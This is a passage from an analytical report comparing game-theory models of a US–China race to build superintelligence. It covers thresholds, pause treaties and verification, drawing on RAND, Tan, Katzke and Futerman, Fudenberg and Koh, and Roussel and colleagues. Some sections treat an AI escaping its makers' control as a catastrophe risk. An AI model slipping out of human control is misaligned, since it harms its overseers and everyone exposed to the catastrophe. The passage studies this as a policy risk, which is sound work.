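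The author replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, are not considering life extension, though the heads of AI companies might well be. The commenter answered that leaders will start to think about life extension and extinction at about the same time, since both follow fairly obviously from taking superintelligence seriously.

The commenter's view is the better forecast. The author's reply describes what officials believe now, and most of them have not yet fully accepted the premise the model rests on. A government frightened enough to consider a halt would presumably also have heard what it would be giving up. If its leader then valued winning as much as he feared catastrophe, the threshold would return to 50 percent.

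Longer life also differs from military dominance because the loser might share it, since a treatment for ageing works just as well if a rival's machine discovers it. Suppose any controlled superintelligence brings both states an extra benefit of 1, whoever builds it, while V and L remain 1 and D remains 9. The winner now gains 2 and the loser breaks even. The threshold for the assurance game rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent, and below 10 percent the game is a deadlock, because both states would rather run an open race than go without the technology. Hope for shared benefits can therefore weaken the case for a pause more than a desire to beat the other side does, because it makes even losing the race more attractive.

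The commenter also said that a rival who won would be unlikely to wipe out the losers and might share many of their values. That reduces L, which makes pausing less frightening but does not by itself change the threshold.

### Where a government would get its probability

*We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, collects some estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's head of alignment science gave 10 percent, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 10 to 25 percent. None of the four governs a state. The LessWrong author uses similar statements to argue that, given what the company leaders themselves believe, cooperation with China should be possible. All four estimates reach the threshold at a ratio of 9, though some only just, and none comes near it at a ratio of 1.

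The political scientist objects to treating such figures like lottery odds. Risk, as the political scientist uses the term, has a known distribution, whereas an event with no past cases is uncertain, and a percentage attached to it expresses only how confident someone feels. This partly weakens the model, but a government acts on the risk it perceives and needs no objective probability. The objection does make the switch between games fragile. An official may say 8 percent one month and 12 percent the next without learning anything new, and with a ratio of 9 that change turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

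Sceptics would put the figure far lower. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI may soon act on its own motives, but accepts that governments, criminals and others could use it to do terrible damage. A government that agreed would have a very small p for loss of control, and perhaps no plausible ratio would bring R above T. It could still count a catastrophe caused by misuse, but only if it thought a mutual pause would prevent one. Existing models would stay in use during a pause and would still pose dangers.

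### The Manhattan Trap, premise by premise

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman conclude without estimating p that states face an assurance game. Their paper is an internal critique. They grant the assumptions of people who want to race and argue that those assumptions undermine the case for racing.

They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or obstruct a gradual one, and the new technology would have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons. They also grant that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about survival and security rather than expansion. Political scientists call this last view defensive realism.

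Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions, starting with war. If superintelligence would cancel a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, that power has reason to treat a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories while it still could, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They consider three ways a racing state might avoid being attacked by its rival, and find a problem with each. If the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the state has no race to win. Secrecy would probably fail, because the project's power use, buildings, supply chains and staff would give it away. If the rival doesn't attack because it expects to win, the race is close and leaves no time for caution.

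A state that keeps developing frontier AI after its rival has paused has even fewer ways to avoid attack. A rival that agreed to halt frontier AI evidently understands it, and because it has stopped work, it does not expect to finish first. The state could then avoid attack only by keeping its work secret. The argument's weak point is whether a nuclear power would really attack another over a data centre, a doubt that a RAND researcher raised about the credibility of sabotage threats.

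The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that it must be worse and more likely if the advantage is decisive. A machine able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A leap sudden enough to outpace every rival would also leave little time to develop new methods of control, and old ones might not work on a much more capable system. Racing would increase the danger by drawing effort away from research on control.

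The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect, even if the AI obeys its operators. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. A hurried, secret project would also escape public oversight.

They describe the dangers as successive barriers on the way to winning, and small risks at each one add up. If a state puts the chance of ruin from each of the three dangers at 4 percent, the chance of ruin from at least one of them is 11.5 percent. With a ratio of 9, that would put the state over the threshold, even though no single danger would.

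These dangers are Katzke and Futerman's grounds for calling the race a trust dilemma. (The payoff table in their paper does not quite match. Read in the usual order, it makes cooperation the better choice even against a state that defects, which is harmony. Swapping the two numbers in each of the mixed cells gives the game they describe.)

### Accepting the advantage and rejecting the dangers

A government might believe that superintelligence would be decisive but not dangerous. It would then put the chance of catastrophe at about zero and value racing alone at about V, which is more than a mutual pause offers. The trust dilemma does not follow for such a government.

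Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, come close to the position that Katzke and Futerman need to answer, which combines hope for a decisive advantage from AI with refusal of arms control. They reject arms control but make a weaker claim about AI, expecting it to amplify a state's power significantly.

Katzke and Futerman would call the position inconsistent, since the advantage itself creates the dangers. Their case is strongest on severity. It is hard to see how a machine could defeat any army on earth and yet be harmless when out of control. That is a reason to think D is large, but it is little evidence about p. On likelihood, they argue only that control is harder to keep if progress is sudden than if it is slow. A government could agree, raise its estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, and remain far below a threshold of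 10 percent.

A state could also imagine winning more slowly, by pulling steadily ahead until no one could catch up, with time to test each step. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because the states falling behind would foresee the result and intervene, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. But this is a judgement about how the technology will develop, and the assumption of decisive advantage does not by itself rule out the slower path.

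Whether concentrated power counts as a danger depends on who is deciding. An American president who cared about the constitution would see it as a loss, but one who expected to control the AI might see it as a benefit of winning. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, but they would have reason to fear a faction that gained control of the AI.

Much of the argument rests implicitly on defensive realism. A state that wants only security gains little from dominating the world, so its V is small. If V is close to zero, so is the threshold, and almost any chance of catastrophe makes a mutual pause preferable. This is why Katzke and Futerman can say that their conclusion holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. A state that wants supremacy for its own sake has a large V and could race alone even if it accepted every danger on their list. Even a purely defensive state might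 value victory if it doubted that its rival would stay paused forever, because winning would permanently end that worry.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how such a doubt can lead a cautious state to build. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The US regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds and accepts the smaller risk. If it thought the chance of China building was below 10 percent, it would hold back. The example is consistent with a trust dilemma, because the US races out of distrust and would do so even if it didn't want a solo lead.

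### Limits that a rival could check

A state in this position needs a treaty that provides evidence of compliance. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which finds that arms control inspections often fail because they reveal either too little to prove compliance or so much that they expose military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout a country and whose civilian and military forms look alike. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence alone, because superintelligence would need enormous, visible data centres and no economy yet depends on it. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could change this.

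Above the threshold, Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint no longer depends on penalties for cheating, but each government still needs a reason to expect the other to comply. In their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, each government could have reason to expect the other to stop.

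### Stag hunts without a catastrophe

Other writers favour cooperation for reasons that have little to do with loss of control. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer two states are in a contest for powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes. If both got transformative AI at about the same time, the balance of power would survive. In the symbols used here, the argument is that L is larger than V, so an even race is a bad bet for both sides. This supports R > P but not R > T, because with no risk of catastrophe a state would still gain by racing against a rival that had stopped. The truce would also not be a pause, since both states would end up with the technology.

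Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, use the term "stag hunt" even more loosely. They wrote after Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25 percent fee. Critics accused him of sacrificing national security. Babic and Wong reply that such sales also benefit American households and give the US leverage over countries that depend on its technology.

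Babic and Wong identify the game by the kind of resource at stake. They define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models differ on both points, because a company can refuse to serve a country's users, as OpenAI did with China, and one person's use of a model need not prevent another's. Babic and Wong say that some economists call this a stag hunt. But a stag hunt is usually defined by its payoffs, and a resource that many can share could give rise to any of the five games, depending on what each side would gain by refusing to share it.

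In Babic and Wong's version of the stag hunt, the reward for cooperation (the stag) is partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalating crisis in which each side overestimates the threat from the other, or a reckless use of AI in war. The rest is commercial gain from developing AI for the public's benefit. Both countries would continue to build AI, trade in it and argue over its rules. Someone could accept all of this and still oppose a pause, because it would sacrifice some of the commercial gain that Babic and Wong want the two countries to pursue together.

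## Whether a shared catastrophe deters a state once its rival is racing

A government that prefers a mutual pause to a solo lead may still face a rival that is racing. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, argues that fear of catastrophe then has no effect on what the government does. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026) describes a "suicide region" in which rational states deploy an AI system that they expect to leave them worse off. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Washington and Beijing, arguing that both governments know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

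### A contest to deploy first

Economists usually expect caution from someone facing a costly decision that cannot be undone. Waiting brings information, which is worth more the worse a mistake would be. Competition weakens this effect, because whoever waits may lose the prize. Tan argues that even a very large disaster would not hold two competitors back if it would strike both of them.

In his model, either of two states can deploy AGI at any moment, and the contest ends when one does. The value of AGI, V, grows over time with random ups and downs. The chance of catastrophe, p, falls as the states spend longer on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Doubling the research time squares this chance, so 20 percent would become 4 percent.

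The state that deploys first pays a cost I. If the system is safe, that state keeps most of V and its rival gets a share s. Tan puts s close to zero, because he expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily and economically. If the system is not safe, each state loses D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − p)(1 − s)V − pD − I

Coming second: (1 − p)sV − pD

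Both lines contain −pD. Subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves (1 − p)(1 − 2s)V − I. As long as s is below one half, a state therefore does better by deploying first whenever

V > I/[(1 − p)(1 − 2s)]

D does not appear in this condition, a result that Tan calls the cancellation effect. D does appear in the condition for deployment to be worth more than nothing:

V > (I + pD)/[(1 − p)(1 − s)]

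The suicide region lies between these two values of V. A state there expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys first. The table shows an invented case in which V is 3, I is 1, p is 20 percent, and the second state gets nothing.

| | D = 9 | D = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −0.4 | −18.4 |
| Payoff from coming second | −1.8 | −19.8 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 1.4 | 1.4 |
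| Value of V above which deploying first beats coming second | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Value of V above which deploying is worth more than nothing | 3.5 | 26 |

Making the catastrophe 11 times worse leaves the advantage of deploying first at 1.4. The suicide region, which ran from 1.25 to 3.5, now runs from 1.25 to 26. This is Tan's most striking result, that a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which states deploy against their own interest. (His printed proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, which gives one expression the wrong sign, but the conclusion is correct.)

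One limitation Tan lists is his assumption that catastrophe would harm both states equally. The cancellation holds without this assumption because each state compares only its own two payoffs, but it does require p to be the same whichever state deploys.

### The suicide region as an assurance game

Tan's result seems to contradict RAND's model, in which a large enough danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Tan attributes the difference to timing. RAND's model starts before the race, when each country can still choose to cooperate, while Tan's starts with the race under way and assumes the rival is accelerating.

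The term pD therefore cancels only when a state compares P and S, its payoffs from racing and from pausing against a rival that races. If the rival has paused, the state compares R and T, its payoffs from pausing and from racing. It can then avoid the catastrophe by pausing too, so pD counts against racing.

Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons includes this second case. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first survives, provided its rival fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth about zero, and a first strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + pD)/(1 − p), a threshold that rises with D. A state whose AI rival has paused faces the same calculation. If I is zero, the condition becomes p < V/(V + D), which is the LessWrong essay's threshold for preferring to race alone.

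The suicide region is an assurance game if the outcome where neither state deploys is worth zero. With V at 3 and D at 9, a state gets −0.4 if it deploys while its rival holds back (T), 0 if neither deploys (R), and −1.8 if only its rival does (S). If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, it gets −1.1 (P). Neither state would want to break a mutual pause, but each would race if its rival did. If V rises to 5, T becomes 1.2 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Tan's finding that a larger catastrophe widens the suicide region is therefore partly hopeful, because it also widens the range of prizes for which two states would keep a pause if they trusted each other to do so.

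Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Unchanged payoffs are no obstacle in an assurance game, but a better reason for doubt may follow from his model. V grows and p falls over time, so deploying alone may eventually become worthwhile. Each state would then have reason to move before the other, like players who know which round of a repeated game is the last, and this could bring both back into the suicide region. Tan does not work this out, since his thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment and he leaves the value of waiting to later research. If the reasoning holds, two states could not rely on a pause that both expected to end in a race to deploy.

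### Trusting one's own safety work more

D matters again if a state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. If it puts the risk at 20 percent when it deploys and 30 percent when its rival does, the advantage of deploying first rises from 1.4 to 2.3 with D at 9, and to 11.3 with D at 99. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium". It gives the governments most afraid of catastrophe the strongest reason to hurry, and it is one of his reasons for doubting that a limited disaster would slow the race.

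Both governments can hold this belief at once, although at most one of them can be right. If a government thinks its rival is the more careful of the two, the premium is negative, and the government becomes more willing to let its rival go first as D grows. The premium is zero against a rival that has stopped, because that rival has no unsafe system to forestall.

### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One makes the deploying state privately liable. The state would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian beforehand and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply at deployment because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential catastrophe.

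Tan calculates that the deposit must equal 2D. A planner looking after both states would count the catastrophe twice, once for each of them. The deploying state's own loss has cancelled out of its decision, so the deposit has to supply the full amount. With D at 9 it would be 18. (Tan's formula takes the deposit away only with probability p. The scheme he describes would take it from any state that deployed without a certificate, in which case 2pD, or 3.6, would be enough.)

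Tan concedes that no government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He expects a smaller deposit to help somewhat, especially against disasters that people would survive. Enforcement is the harder problem between the United States and China, because his model assumes an authority that can impose the liability. Two governments willing to give a custodian that power might find it easier to agree on a pause.

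His other remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, the winner would promise part of its gains to the loser. This raises s, which makes coming second less frightening. The share that brings the states' behaviour into line with the planner's is

s = pD/(I + 2pD)

In the example, the share is 39 percent when D is 9 and 49 percent when D is 99. At exactly half, the winner gains no more than the loser and has also incurred I, so each state would rather let the other go first. Tan would combine prize-sharing with inspections. He expects inspections to calm the early stages of a race, but a lagging state could also learn from them that its rival was about to finish, and deploy an unsafe system in response.

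A promise to share the prize is hard to believe because the winner would have to keep it after winning. Tan puts s near zero because he expects the winner to dominate everyone else, and a dominated loser could not enforce the promise. The promise is more believable if the winner's advantage is limited, but then states would also be less afraid of coming second.

### When a second racer adds danger

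Tan's model and RAND's both include the assumption that a state does not make catastrophe less likely by holding back. But if two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one, a state can lower the risk by pausing, even while its rival races on.

The numbers from the LessWrong example (V = 1, L = 1 and D = 9) show how much extra danger it would take. The calculation is this report's own. Let p be the risk when one state races and p₂ the risk when both do. Since V equals L, a mutual race is worth −p₂D, and pausing alone is worth −(1 − p)L − pD. Pausing is the better reply to a racing rival if

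p₂ − p > (1 − p)L/D

| Risk from one racer | Payoff from pausing alone | Pausing beats racing against a racer if two-sided risk exceeds | Game below that level | Game above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.6 | 28.9% | Assurance game | Harmony |
| 5% | −1.4 | 15.6% | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |

If one state racing alone creates a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a second racer has to add about 9 percentage points of risk before the second state is deterred from racing. Each state would then pause whatever the other did. If the risk from one racer is 5 percent, the second has to add about 11 points. Each state would then pause if it were sure the other would race, but would race if it expected the other to pause.

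One simple way to estimate the extra risk is to treat the two programmes as independent dangers, either of which could end in catastrophe. If each carries a 20 percent risk, the combined risk is 36 percent, well above the level in the table. If each carries a 5 percent risk, the combined risk is 9.75 percent, below that level.

The result depends heavily on L. If a government considers defeat as bad as catastrophe (L = 9), it loses 9 by pausing alone, whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Racing cannot turn out worse than that and might turn out better, so no amount of added risk makes pausing the better reply. The Lowy Institute article comes close to this view, treating guaranteed defeat as worse than a high probability of catastrophe.

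*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition itself creates danger. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level, which makes disaster more likely if it wins.

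How far the teams go depends partly on their enmity, e. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ and e both at 1, two teams face a 50 percent risk and five face 80 percent. A single team has nobody to beat and takes every precaution. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 percent for five.

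In this model, adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows its own skill but not the others', only the less skilled teams cut corners. When skill matters much more than haste, adding teams makes it less likely that a corner-cutting team wins. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, full knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. This complicates the case for calming a race through transparency, though the finding concerns knowledge of rivals' abilities, not proof that they have stopped.

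*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a more recent paper, reaches a similar result for AI companies. In its model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to advancing AI. Each gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger. In an illustrative calibration, two racing laboratories face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, three face 75 percent, and four or five face 81 percent. Total danger at any given common pace is the same however many laboratories there are, so the increase comes entirely from the laboratories working faster. A common rule on pace would lower the risk to 6 percent, and under Gan's formula a lone laboratory would choose that same pace.

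Going from one laboratory to two thus adds 47 points, far more than the 9 or 11 in the table. But Gan takes the 75 percent for three laboratories from a published scenario, and the other figures depend on it. Neither Gan nor Armstrong and colleagues measured how much danger a second great power would add. They do give reason to think it might add some, and Aschenbrenner's case for a comfortable lead depends on the same idea.

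The benefit of pausing alone also depends on how the rival responds. In Gan's model, when one of two laboratories slows down slightly, the other does too, because the race is then less close. A government that expected its rival to keep going at full speed could not count on this slowdown.

### When the rival can respond

Tan treats the rival's racing as fixed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that can watch each other and respond. Each firm advances at a steady speed until it stops for good. The danger depends only on how far the leading firm has gone, so a firm that stops does not reduce the danger if an equally advanced rival keeps racing. When the danger is high relative to the gain from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

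If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot continue past the point where a firm left racing alone would rather stop too. At that point, either firm can end the race by stopping, because it knows its rival will follow. When detection is slow, the first firm to stop loses ground while its rival unknowingly races on, and both remain exposed to the danger. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

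In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The alternative to racing is "pacing", a milder restraint than a pause, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety research allows.

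The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

| Danger of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, with no permanent race |

The middle range resembles an assurance game. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. In one example from this range, a leader facing a rival committed to racing earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down. It therefore keeps racing, although both firms would be better off pacing from an equal start. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain and permanent racing harder.

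Secrecy matters most in the middle range. If a firm can develop a system internally for some time before its rival sees it, the firm can build a lead that later retaliation will not erase, so pacing may survive only if that delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh find that above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

Tan's conclusion also stops applying above the upper cutoff, where a larger danger does deter a firm whose rival is racing. A firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, because its own technology sets the level of danger and the added safety is worth more than the lead it loses. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profits, and they think firms that also counted the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. They suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the effect of restraint would depend on which state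 is ahead. A state that is level with its rival or behind it could lower the danger by slowing down only if its rival slowed down in response.

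## Leaders, followers and states that prefer the race

Most of the models so far give both states the same payoffs. In practice, one rival may fear defeat more than the other, and one is usually ahead. Either difference can give the two governments payoffs from different games.

### Refusing a treaty that would work

The LessWrong essay's model contains no deadlock (T > P > R > S) because it assumes that defeat is as bad as victory is good, so an even race offers no expected gain. Some governments might fear defeat less because they expect their nuclear deterrent to survive or think they could copy the winner's technology within a few years. For example, a government might set the harm from defeat at a fifth of the gain from victory (V = 1, L = 0.2) and still consider catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good (D = 9).

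| Perceived risk | Races alone (T) | Both pause (R) | Both race (P) | Pauses alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.38 | Deadlock |
| 7% | 0.30 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.82 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.48 | −1.96 | Assurance game |

Deadlock ends at the risk that makes a mutual race worth no more than a mutual pause:

p = (V − L)/(V − L + 2D)

Here that is 0.8/18.8, or about 4 percent. From there up to 10 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent it is an assurance game. Other things being equal, a government that worries little about losing is therefore harder to bring into a treaty than one that fears it. An even race gives it equal chances of winning 1 and losing 0.2, and it prefers those odds to a treaty until the risk of catastrophe reaches about 4 percent.

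An assurance changes only what a government believes its rival will do. At a risk of either 2 or 7 percent, racing is the government's dominant strategy, so even certainty about the rival would not change its choice. A treaty that bound both sides would give it a payoff of 0. It would welcome that treaty at 7 percent, where it expects −0.26 from an open race, but turn it down at 2 percent, where it expects 0.21.

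The state that prefers the race might still sign a treaty it could break. If it raced in secret while its rival complied, its payoff would be 0.80, so signing does not prove that a state has left deadlock. Inspections good enough to prevent cheating would remove its only reason to sign. To win its honest agreement, the rival would have to offer it something worth more than 0.21, perhaps in trade, or persuade it that the risk is above 4 percent.

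*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, describes another way deadlock can arise. Two states decide whether to join an agreement on safe development, under which they would keep building AI and divide the benefits. In its example, each state values a beneficial AI at 13 and puts the harm from a dangerous one at 7. Each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of building a beneficial AI alone. The agreement would raise that chance only to 75 percent, and each state would keep half the benefit. Cooperation is worth about 3.1 to each state and open competition 4.9, so neither wants the agreement.

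Dividing the benefits differently would not help, because each state would need more than 68 percent of them. Greater fear would help, because with the essay's other numbers unchanged, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the feared harm exceeds about 12 and an assurance game once it exceeds about 30. As fear grows, the games appear in the same order as in the table above, although the two models have little else in common.

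### A model with a leader and a follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the May 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues, gives one state a lead. Each state chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − a, where a is the winner's advantage. At a = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at a = 0 it does as well as the winner. A catastrophe costs both states K, so K = 5 means a loss five times the size of the prize. (The paper's own letters for a and K are W and C.)

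Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and that a pausing state that wins has none. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

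w = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ is uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory, and when it is large, the contest is close to a coin toss. With σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 percent chance and a gap of 0.2 gives it 88 percent.

A state that races while its rival pauses moves faster, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^b, where b = p/σ. With p at 15 percent and σ at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.5, so if two states are level and only one races, it has an 82 percent chance of winning.

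Let y be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state prefers a mutual pause to racing alone (R > T) if

K > (a/p)(1 − e^(−b))y − 1

It prefers pausing alone to joining a race (S > P) if

K > [(1 − p)a/p](e^b − 1)y − 1

The leader and the follower have different values of y, so there are four thresholds in all. They divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** a mutual race is the only stable outcome. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
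- **Trust:** a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in an assurance game.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.
- **Safe harmony:** a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

The next table gives the range of K for each world when the winner takes everything (a = 1), uncertainty is 0.1 and racing carries a 15 percent risk.

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
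|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | None | None | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

When two states are evenly matched, a mutual pause can hold once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but a race remains possible until catastrophe is almost nine times as bad. This range, the trust world, shrinks as one state pulls ahead and disappears at a gap of about 0.13, where the leader has a 79 percent chance of winning.

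The leader and the follower behave very differently at a gap of 0.2. When K = 2, for example, a leader facing a racing follower gets 0.45 by racing and 0.51 by pausing. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to less than 6. If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.12 by pausing too and 0.21 by racing, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

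Once K passes 3.6, the follower pauses too. It would still race if the leader did, so it has the preferences of an assurance game. But the leader would now pause whatever the follower did, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear pausing alone. A leader can therefore remove the problem of trust by itself if it is frightened enough and the follower can see that it is.

### How sensitive the worlds are

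When neither state leads, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 shifts the trust world down to between 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has a larger effect. The trust world then lies between 0.8 and 2.2, with safe harmony above 2.2. Roussel and colleagues explain that when nobody is sure superintelligence is possible, neither state can be sure of winning a sprint.

Their formula does not quite describe that doubt, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them builds superintelligence however large σ is. Raising σ only makes the winner depend more on luck and less on haste. To represent a government that thinks the whole project might fail, the formula would need another outcome in which neither state wins.

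The model also ties danger to speed, since p appears in b. Raising the risk of racing from 15 to 30 percent therefore also doubles the boost, and the upper limit of the trust world between level states rises from 8.9 to about 21. If a government instead learned that racing at the same speed was twice as dangerous as it had thought, the boost would stay the same and the upper limit would fall to about 3.1. Such news would make pausing alone more attractive, whereas deliberately taking bigger risks for more speed would make a paused state easier to overtake.

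Roussel and colleagues also argue that perceived risk is rising. In a plain-language essay about the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven says a moratorium becomes stable because the expected payoff from racing turns negative. In the model, however, a moratorium can be stable while that payoff is still positive. At the lower edge of the trust world, a state level with its rival expects half the prize from racing alone, the same as from a mutual pause.

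### A pause that still has a winner

The paper defines pausing as a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible. In its equations, however, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk, and wins the prize. A mutual pause in the model therefore amounts to slower, perfectly safe development.

This settles one of the three preferences in advance. If both states race, each keeps its chance of winning but faces the 15 percent risk, so

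P = (1 − p)R − pK

P is therefore lower than R whenever catastrophe does any harm, so deadlock cannot occur. Like RAND's model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports careful development but leaves open whether states would rather go without superintelligence than race for it.

Replacing this with a real halt changes the results considerably. Suppose that nobody builds superintelligence while both states pause, that a state pausing alone is certain to lose, and that losing safely leaves a state no worse off than a mutual halt would. With the risk still at 15 percent, two evenly matched states are in deadlock if K is below 2.8, in a prisoner's dilemma if it is between 2.8 and 5.7, and in an assurance game if it is above 5.7. A government that thought defeat worse than a halt would leave deadlock at a lower value of K.

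Safe harmony disappears if a state that pauses really stops. In the paper, a state that pauses alone might still win and would then build the technology safely, so its restraint reduces the danger. A state that has stopped cannot win, so the harm from a catastrophe does not affect its choice, as in Tan's model.

### Whether parity makes the temptation worst

Roussel and colleagues say that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, but their own thresholds support this only for the leader. A level state will break a mutual pause unless K exceeds 1.6. A leader with a gap of 0.2 will keep the pause at any K, because it already has an 88 percent chance of winning safely and haste would add only 9 percentage points. For the follower, the threshold rises to 3.6 at a gap of 0.2 and towards 4.2 as the gap widens.

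A small lead can therefore be worse than none. With K at 2.5, evenly matched states could settle on either a pause or a race. With a gap of 0.1 between them, they can only race, because the follower would break any pause and the leader knows it. At a gap of 0.2, the leader holds back and the follower races alone.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) make the opposite case about parity in the Lawfare article mentioned earlier, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They argue that a closer contest is a reason to race less. They were responding to events in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder.

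One analogy is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might sensibly run. If both start together and can agree to cancel the race, they should. Leaving catastrophe aside, a state prefers the race to cancellation only if its chance of winning exceeds L/(V + L), where V is the gain from victory and L is the loss from defeat, both measured against cancellation. If defeat is four times as bad as victory is good, that chance must be above 80 percent.

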